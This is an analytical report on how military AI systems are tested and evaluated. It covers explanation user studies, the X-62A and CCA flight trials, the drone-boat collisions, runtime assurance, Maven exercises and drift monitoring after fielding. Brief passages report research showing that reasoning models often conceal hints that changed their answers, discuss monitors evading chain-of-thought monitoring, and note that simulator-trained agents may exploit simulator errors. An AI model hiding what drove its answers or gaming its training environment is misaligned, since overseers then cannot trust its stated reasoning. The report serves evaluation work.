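Asking people to predict what a classifier will do is also a limited test of an explanation. In a separate user study, *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), heat maps significantly improved people's predictions of an image classifier's output, but the success rate was only 60.7%. Hamid, Dodge and colleagues warn that the usual ways of scoring such predictions can give misleading results. An analyst might also get better at predicting the classifier without getting better at her job, which is to identify the vehicle.

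### Do explanations catch errors or increase acceptance?

In early experiments, people made better decisions with an AI that explained itself than they did alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight such results, and in every one the AI alone did better than the person and AI together. In one experiment, people alone could spot fake reviews 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and the two together about 75%. Anyone who accepted every answer from that AI would have scored 87%. An explanation could therefore raise people's scores just by making them more willing to accept the AI's answers, without helping them catch its mistakes.

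Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally good, so that people would gain little by accepting the AI's answers blindly. The 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. In the review tasks, each participant judged 50 reviews, found out after each one whether they were right, and earned an extra bonus for scoring above 90%. The AI scored 84%, so nobody could earn that bonus by accepting all its answers. The explanations highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI's answer.

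On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% when they saw the AI's answer and its confidence. When the AI also highlighted words, they scored 88%, which was not significantly different. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer helped people when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong, but the overall score did not show these opposite effects. On the book reviews, however, the explanations improved people's performance by about 5% when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people could easily see its mistakes and learned to be careful.

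Better explanations did not solve the problem. For the logic questions, a researcher wrote an argument for every option, including the wrong ones, which shows how easily a bad answer can come with a fluent argument. Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the AI's top two answers when it was unsure. People then agreed with its uncertain answers less often, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly, because doubting an answer did not tell them which one was right.

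Other experiments have had similar results. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) ran a randomised trial in which people guessed ages from photographs with an AI's help. The AI's predictions improved their guesses, but heat maps meant to explain the predictions made no significant difference to their accuracy or trust, whether the maps were real or randomly generated. If people respond to real and random maps in the same way, they are not using them to check the AI's predictions.

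In a user study described on AIhub, a website about AI research, most people who saw highlights found them helpful but made significantly worse decisions. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, tested explanations of an AI's question answering with 136 participants. Participants found heat maps made by people more helpful than those made by machines, but participants who trusted the AI and its explanations more tended to perform worse. A questionnaire asking analysts whether they like a display could therefore favour one that leads to worse decisions.

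JKU VDS Lab's *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust*, however, describes three studies of people identifying mushrooms using an AI, in which visual explanations helped participants judge when to trust the AI and make more correct decisions. The best evidence that explanations can reduce over-reliance comes from experiments with mazes.

### When checking costs less than doing the task

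Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people who accept wrong advice are often choosing how much effort to put in. They can do the task themselves, check the AI's answer, or accept it without checking. An explanation will reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier.

In five studies, 731 people had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the AI's answer, and others also saw its path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

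In small and medium mazes, the drawn path did not change how often people accepted wrong answers. In the largest mazes (50 squares by 50), it reduced over-reliance. Solving a maze that size alone takes much more effort than following a line to see whether it crosses a wall. Over-reliance also fell when the explanation was easier to use. A drawn path, for example, takes less work to check than a written list of moves ("left, up, right"). In the fourth study, people relied on the AI less when a correct answer earned more money, which fits the idea that they were weighing effort against benefit.

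This account explains much of the disagreement. Someone who has to read a beer review to check the highlighted words might as well judge the review herself, so highlights save her almost nothing. The same calculation applies to the analyst. Suppose she has ten minutes for 60 labels, nine of which are wrong, and cannot tell in advance which ones to examine:

| What she does | Time per label | Labels examined | Wrong labels among them, on average |
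|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the vehicle herself | 30 seconds | 20 | 3 |
| Checks a slow explanation | 25 seconds | 24 | 3.6 |
| Checks a quick explanation | 8 seconds | All 60 | 9 |

The table shows the most errors the analyst could catch. She will catch fewer if the explanation looks convincing when the label is wrong. In the mazes, every wrong answer came with a path through a wall, because the researchers designed the explanations that way. Most explanations of a vehicle label contain no such obvious sign of error. A heat map centred on the vehicle fits both "launcher" and "truck", so the analyst still has to identify the vehicle herself. An explanation must therefore be easy to check and also look different when the answer is wrong.

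A link to a second picture of the same vehicle, taken from another angle an hour earlier, might pass both tests. A link to a site record might also pass them, if the analyst can see at once that the record describes a different site. These are predictions from the maze results, and a command could test them with planted errors, as it could any other change to the display.

Confidence scores work differently because an analyst can use them to decide what to check. In Bansal's two review tasks, the 25 reviews on which the AI was less confident, half the total, contained seven of its eight mistakes. Someone who checked only those reviews could have caught all seven. This result is impressive, but the reviews resembled the training data and the researchers had recalibrated the scores. Every group with AI help also saw the confidence score, so the rise from 82% to 89% does not show how much the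 score contributed. Vaccaro's wider analysis found no significant benefit from displaying confidence.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An analyst can check an explanation quickly and still be misled if the explanation does not reflect what produced the label. Testers can test for this by changing something and running the system again. For example, if a heat map shows the vehicle's canister in red, they can cover the canister. If the score barely changes, the map was wrong about the canister's importance. Alipour and colleagues used a related method. They edited a model's attention map, which records the parts of a picture the model gives most weight to, and measured the effect.

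To test written reasoning, testers add information that might influence the answer. Suppose a language model receives a description of a vehicle and recommends "truck". Testers then add a line stating that the commander expects to find launchers in the area, and the recommendation changes to "launcher". The added line evidently caused the change, so a written justification that discusses only wheels and canisters is unfaithful, even if every statement in it about the vehicle is true.

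Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran this kind of test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave multiple-choice questions to two reasoning models, language models that write out their working before they answer. The models saw each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular option, and the researchers examined the cases in which the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. The rates were lower on harder questions. Explanations that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation can still omit something that changed the answer.

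These models are old, and a military system may do better or worse. A hint is also an unusually simple influence, because a model can use it without working through any steps. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that written reasoning reveals much more when the model cannot do the task without it. A long calculation of fuel and travel times may therefore be fairly reliable evidence of how a model reached its plan.

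But some of the influences that matter most in a headquarters resemble hints. A commander's stated expectation, an old database entry or a label from another program can determine the model's answer in one step. The model might adopt any of these and then justify its answer by the picture. An officer who reads that justification would believe she had two independent reasons to strike, the database entry and the picture, when she had only one.

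Testers could measure how often a particular tool's justifications mention something that changed its recommendation. They might prepare 200 cases with and without an old site record, and find that the record changes the recommendation in 60. If the justification mentions the record in 20 of those, the tool discloses this influence a third of the time. They should run each version several times, because a language model's answer can change by chance. A good result would apply only to the influences they thought to test.

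The Pentagon's manual on operational testing excludes generative AI, so it does not require such experiments for language models. For the systems it covers, the manual includes interpretability in the evaluation and defines it as "the degree to which decisions made by the model can be interpreted by humans". A plausible explanation could do well by that definition even if it misrepresented how the model reached its decision. The evaluation would be much more useful if it also tested whether the explanation changes when the real cause of the decision changes.

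### Tested reliability or reasons

These results give some reason to spend money on measuring error rates instead of on explanations. People routinely rely on things they cannot explain, including some medicines whose effects doctors measured long before anyone understood how they worked. If a classifier has found 90% of launchers in a good test under the relevant conditions, an analyst has a sound basis for using it. A heat map adds little to that and may lead her to accept wrong labels. Outsiders can also check a test result more easily than an account of what happened inside the model.

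The usual reply is that a commander must decide about one particular vehicle, while an error rate describes vehicles in general. The rate also covers only the conditions that testers sampled. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) says that fielded models are certain to meet conditions missing from their training data. The committee's example is a model that mislabels an object that was not in its training data, with serious consequences if the label informs a targeting decision. The test report may not cover such a case, and a sign that the classifier was responding to the trees could be the only warning.

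This reply is right about the need, but it does not show that current explanations meet it. The experiments give little reason to expect a heat map to warn an analyst who has ten seconds. Testers are better placed because they can look for the same strange pattern across thousands of maps, then confirm it by changing the pictures. For the analyst, knowing how reliable the model was in tests under the conditions she faces seems more valuable than any of these explanations of its internal reasoning. The most promising addition is a quick link to evidence she can judge for herself.

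A classifier that is right 99% of the time can still be involved in a strike on the wrong building. Investigators then need more than its error rate to establish whether the fault lay in the picture, the model, a database or the officer's decision. A written justification saved at the time shows what the officer read, but it may not show why the software recommended the target. If the command also kept the exact inputs, the model version and its settings, investigators can rerun the case without the suspect record and see whether the recommendation changes.

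## Live trials, exercises and simulation

Most experiments with operators and explanations take place at a desk, on tasks that last seconds or minutes. These experiments cannot show whether an uncrewed aircraft will keep a safe distance from the fighter beside it, or whether a targeting cell can still work when its network fails. To find out, testers need to bring together the machine, its operators and some kind of opponent. They usually start in simulation, where a crash does no physical damage, and finish in exercises with real units.

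### From simulation to exercises

In constructive simulation, simulated people operate simulated systems. In virtual simulation, real people operate simulated systems, as a pilot does in a cockpit simulator. In a live test, real people operate real systems. Testers can also mix the three, for example by sending a real aircraft the radar tracks of simulated enemy aircraft. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems advises programmes to start with mostly constructive tests and add virtual and live parts as the system matures.

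| Step | What it adds | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive simulation | Thousands of runs, including crashes | Real people, sensors and weather |
| Virtual simulation | Operators' decisions and workload | Exact repeats, because people learn |
| Mixed live and virtual test | A real aircraft facing more threats than a range could assemble | Control over the weather and the equipment's faults |
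| Range trial | Real weapons and physical targets | Large numbers of runs |
| Exercise | Whole units, with their networks and chains of command | Most control over what happens |

When a unit does badly in an exercise, the cause often remains uncertain because nobody can recreate the same weather, messages and tired staff. A tester can restart a simulated dogfight that an agent lost, using the same random numbers and changing only the wind.

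Surrogate vehicles provide some of the realism of a live test at lower cost. The guidebook describes testing aircraft software first in simulated physics, then on a small, cheap drone, then on a modified fighter, and finally on the aircraft that will carry it in service. Engineers already know how the surrogate handles, so they can more easily attribute odd behaviour to the new software. But a good result on the surrogate applies to the final aircraft only if the two handle similarly.

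### Testing the simulator

Testers validate a simulator by comparing its predictions with physical tests. The guidebook recommends comparing the spread of the results as well as the average. Suppose a simulator predicts that a drone will pass its leader at an average distance of 2,000 feet, with a standard deviation of 100 feet. The drone would then almost never come within 1,500 feet. If live flights give the same average but the real standard deviation is 400 feet, the drone will come within 1,500 feet on about one pass in ten. Twenty live passes would be enough to reveal the difference in spread, but only for the speeds and weather in which the aircraft flew.

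Simulation is most useful when testers cannot run a scenario live, but that is also when it is hardest to validate. DOT&E, the operational test office, says a simulator called the Joint Simulation Environment made adequate testing of the F-35 fighter possible because testers could run realistic scenarios with dense threats that they could not complete in open air. They therefore could not compare those whole scenarios with live flights. Testers can validate the models of the aircraft, radar and missiles separately, then argue that the combination is also accurate. This argument is weaker for an agent that trained in the simulator, because the agent may have learned to exploit an error in it, such as a simulated aircraft that turns slightly too tightly.

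Simulation can also be slow. The guidebook warns that some decision software works properly only in real time, so running it faster may make the results less realistic. If each simulated engagement lasts ten minutes, the 2,995 clean runs needed for a 0.1% limit on the failure rate would take about three weeks on one machine. That is practical for a major release but too slow for an overnight update.

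### Dogfights with the X-62A

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme tested agents that fly dogfights (close-range fights between aircraft), first in simulation and then in live flight. In a simulator, one agent beat a human pilot in all five matches, but The Washington Times (2024) reported that its developers had not yet trained it to follow the rules that keep pilots safe. The wins are therefore weak evidence of how well an agent would fight in a real aircraft, where it must follow those rules.

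In early December 2022, developers loaded their AI agents into the X-62A, a modified F-16, and flew it several times at Edwards Air Force Base in California, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). By September 2023 the team had made 21 flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to DefenseScoop (2024). That month the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and built up to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, as MeriTalk reported.

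Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout, ready to take control, and AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports that they never needed to. The team changed an average of nearly 4,800 lines of code per flight, so the 21 flights did not all test the same version. Even if they had been independent trials of one system, the absence of takeovers would be consistent with a takeover rate of up to 13%. The flights are better evidence for the team's method, which let it change the software quickly and fly again without a safety pilot having to intervene.

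This was also the programme's stated aim. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed it for DARPA, told Defense News (2024) that the purpose was to show "we can safely test these AI agents". He and the head of the test pilot school said that the X-62A had performed well but declined to say how often it beat the F-16. Without that figure, outsiders cannot use these flights as evidence that the agents fight as well as people, though its absence does not weaken the safety result. The demonstrations continued in 2024, according to DARPA's *ACE*.

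Hefron also said that the Air Force would have to be able to trust such algorithms before using them in the real world. The number of flights and lines of code do not measure trust. The absence of takeovers is weak evidence of it, since the safety pilots may have left the agents in control because the agents flew well or because the pilots were slow to worry. A better measure would record how often each pilot checked on the agent or reached for the controls, and whether this happened more often just before the agent made a mistake. If it did, that would suggest calibrated trust rather than passivity.

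A safety pilot is also a limited safeguard at these speeds. If 1,200 miles per hour was the two aircraft's closing speed, they would cover 2,000 feet in just over a second.

### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The Air Force is now testing aircraft it intends to field. Its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets designed to fly alongside crewed fighters. General Atomics' YFQ-42A was flying by August 2025, according to the Air Force Test Center, and Anduril's YFQ-44A was flying by the end of October (Losey (2025), in *Anduril’s drone wingman begins flight tests*).

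The early tests mostly resembled those of any new aircraft. In February 2026, the Air Force began flights with inert weapons to check the structure, handling and safety of the armed aircraft (ASDNews' *CCA Program Progresses Through Deliberate Weapons Integration Testing* (2026)). The same month, Defense One's *Flight tests validate mix-and-match approach to robot-wingman autonomy* (2026) described tests of a government-owned software architecture that lets one company's autonomy software fly another company's aircraft.

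In July, a YFQ-44A fired a real AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a "digital target", which exists only as data, and the U.S. Air Force emphasised that people kept oversight of the weapon's release. In November, a YFQ-42A fired the same type of missile at another digital target, this time from an internal weapons bay (Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). Such firings are good evidence that the missile leaves the aircraft safely and that the aircraft carries out its operator's command, but much weaker evidence that the aircraft and missile could defeat a real opponent that turns, jams their sensors or releases decoys.

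Two tests in October were more relevant to teamwork. In the first, an F-22 pilot gave high-level commands to one YFQ-44A, whose software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres or tasks, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*. In the second, Shield AI's Hivemind software flew several CCAs in formation for the first time and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). Shield AI did not say how many aircraft took part, which matters because the number of pairs the software must keep apart rises from one with two aircraft to 15 with six.

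Shield AI hopes the Air Force will eventually be able to fly a sortie, update the software overnight and fly again the next day (UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*). At that pace, the programme would need a fixed set of simulated tests to run on each new version and a rule for which changes require another test flight before the aircraft joins an exercise.

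The U.S. Air Force awarded contracts to develop and produce the aircraft in June 2026, before both missile shots and the first formation flight. It plans to have 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032. The CCAs have also flown in a multi-day exercise at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, which MeriTalk says went beyond a traditional flight-test environment. Their first large-scale exercise, Emerald Flag, is due in December (Trevithick (2026), in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*). The most useful results would include how often pilots had to correct the drones and how much a pilot's own flying suffered as the number of drones increased.

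### When the Navy's drone boats collided

In July 2025, during a US Navy test off California, a drone boat stalled unexpectedly. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second drone boat hit the stalled one, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Jeans revealed the collision for Reuters that August and identified the boats' makers as Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. The Maritime Executive judged from video of the collision that the stalled boat was probably Saronic's.

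A few weeks earlier, a BlackSea drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. The captain survived and declined medical attention. The Maritime Executive reports that someone had inadvertently sent the drone boat a command.

One person with direct knowledge told Jeans that both accidents came from a mixture of software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Defense Innovation Unit then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels. The pause does not establish that L3Harris's software was at fault, and the Pentagon did not answer questions about the cause. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product, while Saronic, BlackSea and the Navy declined to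 comment on the accidents.

The natural defence of such trials is that tests are meant to find failures. A collision between two empty boats off California does much less harm than one during a war, and it may reveal a fault that nobody thought to simulate. The Pentagon came close to this defence when it described its tests as a "competitive and iterative approach, between operators and industry". The argument is convincing if the engineers find the cause, correct it and repeat the same test.

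This argument is less convincing as a defence of the wider programme. According to Jeans, the July event was meant to showcase the Pentagon's best drone boats. The Navy had already committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, which was making dozens of boats a month, so any design fault would be expensive to correct. In April, the Navy's procurement unit had called a successful demonstration of the software controlling BlackSea's boats "a major step forward". One successful demonstration rules out few faults, so it was consistent with the failures that followed.

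The boats' problems are also relevant to the CCA programme, which is creating a market for autonomy software from six suppliers. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that modular designs can hide how components depend on one another, and that parts that work separately can fail together. Two aircraft types and six suppliers would give 12 combinations, each needing its own integration tests.

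### A simple controller as a backstop

Runtime assurance can prevent some collisions even when the learned software makes a mistake. Engineers add a simple monitoring program that repeatedly checks measurements such as height, speed and distance to other vehicles. If the vehicle is about to break a limit, the monitor switches control to a backup controller, which has few enough rules for engineers to verify thoroughly. The backup steers the vehicle back to safety, then returns control to the learned controller or ends the mission.

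The monitor must act before the vehicle reaches the limit. Suppose an aircraft must stay above 1,000 feet. If it is descending at speed v, the handover takes t seconds, and the backup can slow the descent at a constant rate a, then the height it needs to recover is

vt + v²/(2a)

If an aircraft is descending at 300 feet per second, the handover takes half a second and the aircraft then decelerates at three times gravity, it needs about 620 feet to stop descending. To keep it above 1,000 feet, the backup must therefore take over at about 1,620 feet. If the aircraft descends twice as fast, it needs about 2,160 feet to stop. A backup that always took over at the same height would therefore act too late in a steep dive or interrupt many safe manoeuvres. The real calculation also has to include the aircraft's attitude, its weight and the terrain, and the guidebook calls defining this boundary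 a significant challenge.

If engineers get the boundary right, they can claim that the aircraft will stay above 1,000 feet whatever the learned controller does, provided that the sensors, monitor and backup work. Testers can check this by deliberately sending the aircraft bad commands, thousands of times in simulation and a few times in flight. The claim doesn't depend on how the learned controller behaves, so testers can keep most of this evidence when developers retrain it, which is a major advantage if they retrain it often.

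Runtime assurance covers only the limits that the monitor checks. A drone that attacks a civilian truck from a permitted height and speed will not trigger the monitor. Runtime assurance also does not show that the aircraft can win a fight or complete its mission. If the backup keeps interrupting the learned controller, the aircraft may be safe but useless, so a test report should include how often the backup took over.

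Whether a response is safe can also depend on what other vehicles are doing. In July, the obstacle was a boat that had stopped, which seems the obvious choice for a boat in trouble. In combat, an enemy who learns what triggers the backup might set it off on purpose, and one who jams the satellite navigation could mislead both the monitor and the learned controller. Testers therefore need to include false sensor readings among the bad inputs.

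### The exercises that shaped Maven

The Maven Smart System is harder to protect in this way, because no simple limit separates a correct target from a wrong one. The 18th Airborne Corps, a US Army force that deploys at short notice, developed Maven's workflow in exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Scarlet Dragon began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise in the basement of the corps's headquarters and now takes place three times a year (U.S. Army's *Scarlet Dragon links military, industry to test artificial intelligence for warfighters*).

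Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, interviewed people who had worked on the system and observed one of its development exercises in June 2023. In these exercises, staff practise finding, identifying and locating possible targets, keeping only the lawful ones, ranking them, assigning each to a unit and firing. The exercises start with basic simulations and end with units firing live rounds at practice targets. In one exercise, the corps searched 7,200 square kilometres between Virginia and Georgia and dropped two bombs on range targets (Army Times, *Army’s ‘Scarlet Dragon’ uses AI with Navy, Air Force and Marine assets*). This shows that the whole process from search to strike can work, but two bombs are too few to calculate a useful error rate.

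In the best-known result, according to Probasco, the corps used Maven to match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Even a saving several times smaller would probably be too large to come only from differences in how the two cells counted their staff.

But the comparison is between an exercise and a war. The 2003 cell had to deal with real enemies and civilians, while the corps could plan its exercise around practice targets. The exercise also took place about two decades later, with better satellites and networks, so Maven may not account for all of the difference. Some of the work may have moved to the people who label pictures and maintain the software. Probasco chose not to publish operational details, and she gives no count of targets processed or mistakes made. A fairer test would give similar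 teams the same targets, with and without Maven, and report both counts for each team.

A widely repeated figure of 1,000 decisions an hour is a goal rather than a result. Twenty people sharing the decisions equally would each have 72 seconds to choose or dismiss a target. One officer approving them all would have 3.6 seconds for each, too little to open a second picture or read a site record.

The exercises seem to have been more useful for improving Maven than for measuring it. Developers worked in 90-day cycles timed to the exercises, and company engineers sat beside the soldiers to teach them and collect complaints. When soldiers noticed that changing weather had made an algorithm less accurate, they worked with its developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. This is encouraging evidence of calibrated trust, although people can only report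 in interviews the declines they noticed.

### From the range to the battle

An opponent on a range is usually more predictable than one in a war. The F-16 pilot who flew against the X-62A could react to what the agent did, which made that trial more demanding than a shot at a digital target. But the pilots had to follow safety rules and a planned sequence of engagements. An enemy could ignore both and study the agent over many fights. Exercise organisers can reproduce some of this by letting the opposing force choose its own tactics and use what it learned on earlier days.

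Jamming is harder to reproduce because peacetime ranges have to restrict powerful jamming, which can disrupt civilian aircraft and communications. Testers usually simulate what the range cannot provide, but DOT&E has told the services that they must do more to model electronic warfare. Adding virtual jammers to a live test won't help much if the jammers are poorly modeled. Until the models improve, commanders should have less confidence in results that depend on a data link than in results about how an aircraft flies.

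Safety rules also change the system under test. If an agent has only flown with a minimum separation of 2,000 feet, the trials provide no direct evidence about how it would fly with a minimum of 500. A command that relaxes the limit in wartime in effect takes the agent outside its operating envelope, even if its code has not changed.

People are usually in better condition during a trial than during a war. A rested crew can catch mistakes that it might miss in the third week of fighting, and an exercise of a few days cannot reproduce months of strain. Some trial conditions do put the system at a disadvantage, as when the organisers of the DASH experiments gave operators unfamiliar problems and stand-in networks. But a test that ends before anyone is tired will probably overstate how well people supervise the software.

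Palantir's engineers were present at Scarlet Dragon, but they also accompanied the corps on several deployments abroad, so their presence in the exercises was partly realistic. The results apply to Maven with expert help at hand, and a unit that loses contact with the engineers may do worse. The corps could measure this by sending the engineers away for the last two days of an exercise, cutting some network links and counting how many wrong targets the tired staff still caught.

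## Evaluation after fielding

Testing "cannot stop at deployment", according to CDAO's briefing slides *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*. Exercises last a few days, but a fielded system may stay in use for years while the enemy, the weather and its own software change. An assurance case for the analyst's classifier therefore needs new measurements taken while the classifier is in service.

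### From the log to the next release

Suppose version 4 of the classifier is in service. The command's computers log each picture, its label and score, the version number, what the analyst did with the label and how long she took. Evaluators need the version number to work out later which model made an error, and the record of the analyst's action to tell which errors she caught.

Software then compares the week's pictures with those in the test set and flags changes. Staff use later pictures, captured equipment or troops' reports to find out what some of the vehicles were. From these outcomes they calculate the classifier's accuracy, compare it with a baseline from the last full test, and apply rules that the programme wrote before fielding. A small fall in accuracy might require a new test. After a large one, the command might go back to version 3, switch the classifier off in snow or withdraw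 it. Meanwhile, developers retrain the model on the new pictures. Testers check the retrained model, version 5, on pictures they have withheld from training, the command releases it, and logging continues with a new baseline.

Going back to version 3 helps only if that version performs better under the changed conditions. If the enemy has found a netting that defeats both versions, the command has to withdraw the classifier, and its analysts need enough recent practice to work without the classifier.

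The CDAO slides advise programmes to save test data for later, because they will almost certainly divide their data badly the first time, and to expect to replace their first metrics. They also recommend using test results to decide which pictures to collect and label next.

### What the manual requires in service

Manual 5000.101 covers most of this cycle but leaves the numbers to each programme:

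| Part of the cycle | What the manual requires | What the programme must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring plan | A way to identify changes in design or environment that may need new tests | How large a change counts |
| Retest triggers | Criteria for new testing and performance reports after fielding | The criteria themselves |
| Detection | Timely detection of data drift, and a record of unexpected outcomes | What "timely" means |
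| Response | Support for automatic alerts, switching off, and return to an earlier version or safer mode | When to use each one |
| Retraining | A statement of when and how often models are trained, with regression tests and version records | The pass marks |

The Department of Defense had good reason not to set one retest threshold for every system, since a two-point fall in accuracy may be trivial for a map-labelling tool and serious for a missile. But without one, a programme could write criteria so loose that nothing ever triggers a retest.

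The manual requires timely detection of data drift, meaning changes in the inputs. Testers must also support the evaluation of any loss of effectiveness caused by model drift or an update. However, the manual has no procedure for finding out, during operations, which labels were right, and this is usually the hardest part of the cycle.

### Changed inputs and lost accuracy

Software can detect input drift without any record of what the vehicles in the pictures actually were. If 10% of the test pictures showed snow and 20% of the new ones do, a program that recognises snow can detect the change. An 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, requires about 69 independent pictures. Successive frames from one flight are not independent, but several drones could probably photograph 69 separate scenes in a day.

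A check for a specific change, such as snow, works only if someone has thought of that change beforehand. A more general method compares the lists of numbers that the classifier computes from each picture, and raises an alarm when the lists from new pictures form a different pattern from the earlier ones. The CDAO's shared test tools include a library that measures the similarity and drift of datasets.

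Such an alarm does not show that accuracy has fallen, since autumn leaves may change every picture without affecting the labels. Accuracy can also fall while the pictures look much the same, for example when the enemy parks convincing decoys where it used to park launchers.

A command also cannot tell from the number of labels alone whether a classifier has become less accurate. Suppose a classifier has 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate in an area where 30% of vehicles are launchers. It labels 30.5% of all vehicles as launchers. If most of the launchers leave and only 5% of vehicles are launchers, that figure drops to about 9%. It would drop just as far if every launcher stayed but new camouflage cut recall to 19%, so that the classifier missed about four launchers out of five. The command would see the same fall in labels in both cases, and only confirmed outcomes would let it tell them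 apart.

### How many confirmed outcomes it takes

Suppose the classifier's labels were right 90% of the time in testing, and the command wants to know if this has fallen to 80%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. If p₀ is the old accuracy and p₁ the new one, the number of confirmed outcomes it needs is approximately

n = [1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

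The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. The numerator is (0.494 + 0.337)² ≈ 0.69 and the denominator is 0.01, so n is about 69. Among 69 labels, a classifier that is still 90% accurate will make about seven errors on average, and one that has dropped to 80% will make about 14.

This is the same number as for the snow, because the percentages are the same, but the software can check every picture for snow. If staff ever confirm only one engagement in 20, they need 69 × 20 = 1,380 engagements:

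| Fall in accuracy | Confirmed outcomes needed | Engagements, if staff confirm one in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 85% | About 250 | About 5,000 |
| 90% to 80% | About 69 | About 1,380 |
| 90% to 50% | About 8 | About 160 |

(The last row uses exact probabilities, because the approximation is poor for such small samples.) A unit with 20 engagements a day would detect a collapse in about eight days. It would need about ten weeks to detect a fall to 80%, and by then the enemy may have changed its methods again.

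Repeating the test also makes a false alarm more likely. A command that tests new data every month at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing is wrong. A stricter threshold for each test reduces that risk but requires even more confirmed outcomes.

### Slow and biased answers from the battlefield

Most confirmed outcomes of strikes come from battle damage assessment, the estimate of what a strike hit and what it did. This usually requires another picture, which may be hard to get. The drone may have left or been shot down, smoke or cloud may cover the site, and the next satellite pass may be hours away. By then the enemy may have towed away the wreck. The assessment may also show that the strike succeeded without showing whether the target was identified correctly. For example, an officer who sees a burning vehicle may not be able to tell whether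 it was a launcher.

Staff are also more likely to confirm some outcomes than others. A launcher loaded with missiles may cause a large explosion, whereas a farm truck struck by mistake leaves a small burnt patch that nobody investigates. In 1,000 engagements with a classifier that is now 80% accurate, staff might confirm 48 of the 800 correct labels and 5 of the 200 wrong ones. The measured accuracy would be 48/53, or 91%, and the command would conclude that nothing had changed since the test, which measured 90%. Data from more engagements would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this bias.

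The command could reduce the error by taking its baseline from early in the deployment, when the same bias was present. But on these figures, the fall from 90% to 80% would appear as one from about 96% to 91%, and detecting it would take about twice as many confirmed outcomes.

Jammed links delay logs and bias the sample that evaluators receive. A drone that loses its connection can store its records until it returns, but some drones never return, and an attack drone destroys its records when it hits its target. The software probably performs worst on the flights with the worst jamming, and those flights are also the most likely to leave no log. Accuracy measured from the logs that arrive could therefore rise as jamming gets worse.

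A better approach is to choose a small number of cases at random and check each one thoroughly, for example by sending a second drone or having two analysts examine the picture without seeing the label. Seventy cases chosen this way would be more useful than several hundred that happened to be easy to confirm. The sample should include pictures in which the classifier found nothing, because damage assessment cannot reveal a launcher that nobody attacked. In heavy fighting, though, a commander may reasonably refuse to divert a drone to check a label from last week.

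### Retraining in days instead of months

The US Navy has shown that the rest of the cycle can be fast. Its Project AMMO updates the models that uncrewed underwater vehicles use to recognise mines and other targets. In autumn 2022, five companies agreed to build prototype tools for modifying, tracking and redeploying the models, and later moved into production, according to ExecutiveBiz. At an exercise in autumn 2023, the Navy showed that it could update a model in a few days instead of six months, a 97% reduction (Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*).

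Domino, one of the companies, claims a little more. Its *What the Navy AI and Data Strategy Asks of Defense Programs* says deployment time fell from six months to six days, which matches the 97%, but adds that retraining cycles fell from 12 months to six days. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reports that the company and its partners then won more money to continue the work and extend it beyond mines.

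These are measures of speed, and a pipeline could deliver a worse model in six days as easily as a better one. Commander Eli Ford said the new models were trained "against an expanded threat environment", and Commander Shaun Lieb said the Navy had become better at detecting targets, as Verdict reported from a Defense Innovation Unit post. Neither statement includes a detection rate or a count of false alarms.

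Mine-hunting is also a favourable case for monitoring, because a mine generally stays in place and a diver or a second vehicle can inspect it. If crews confirmed half of all contacts, they would need only 138 contacts to detect the fall from 90% to 80%. Faster retraining would save much less time for the strike unit in the earlier example, because the unit would still take ten weeks to find out that it needed a new model, even if it could then get one in six days.

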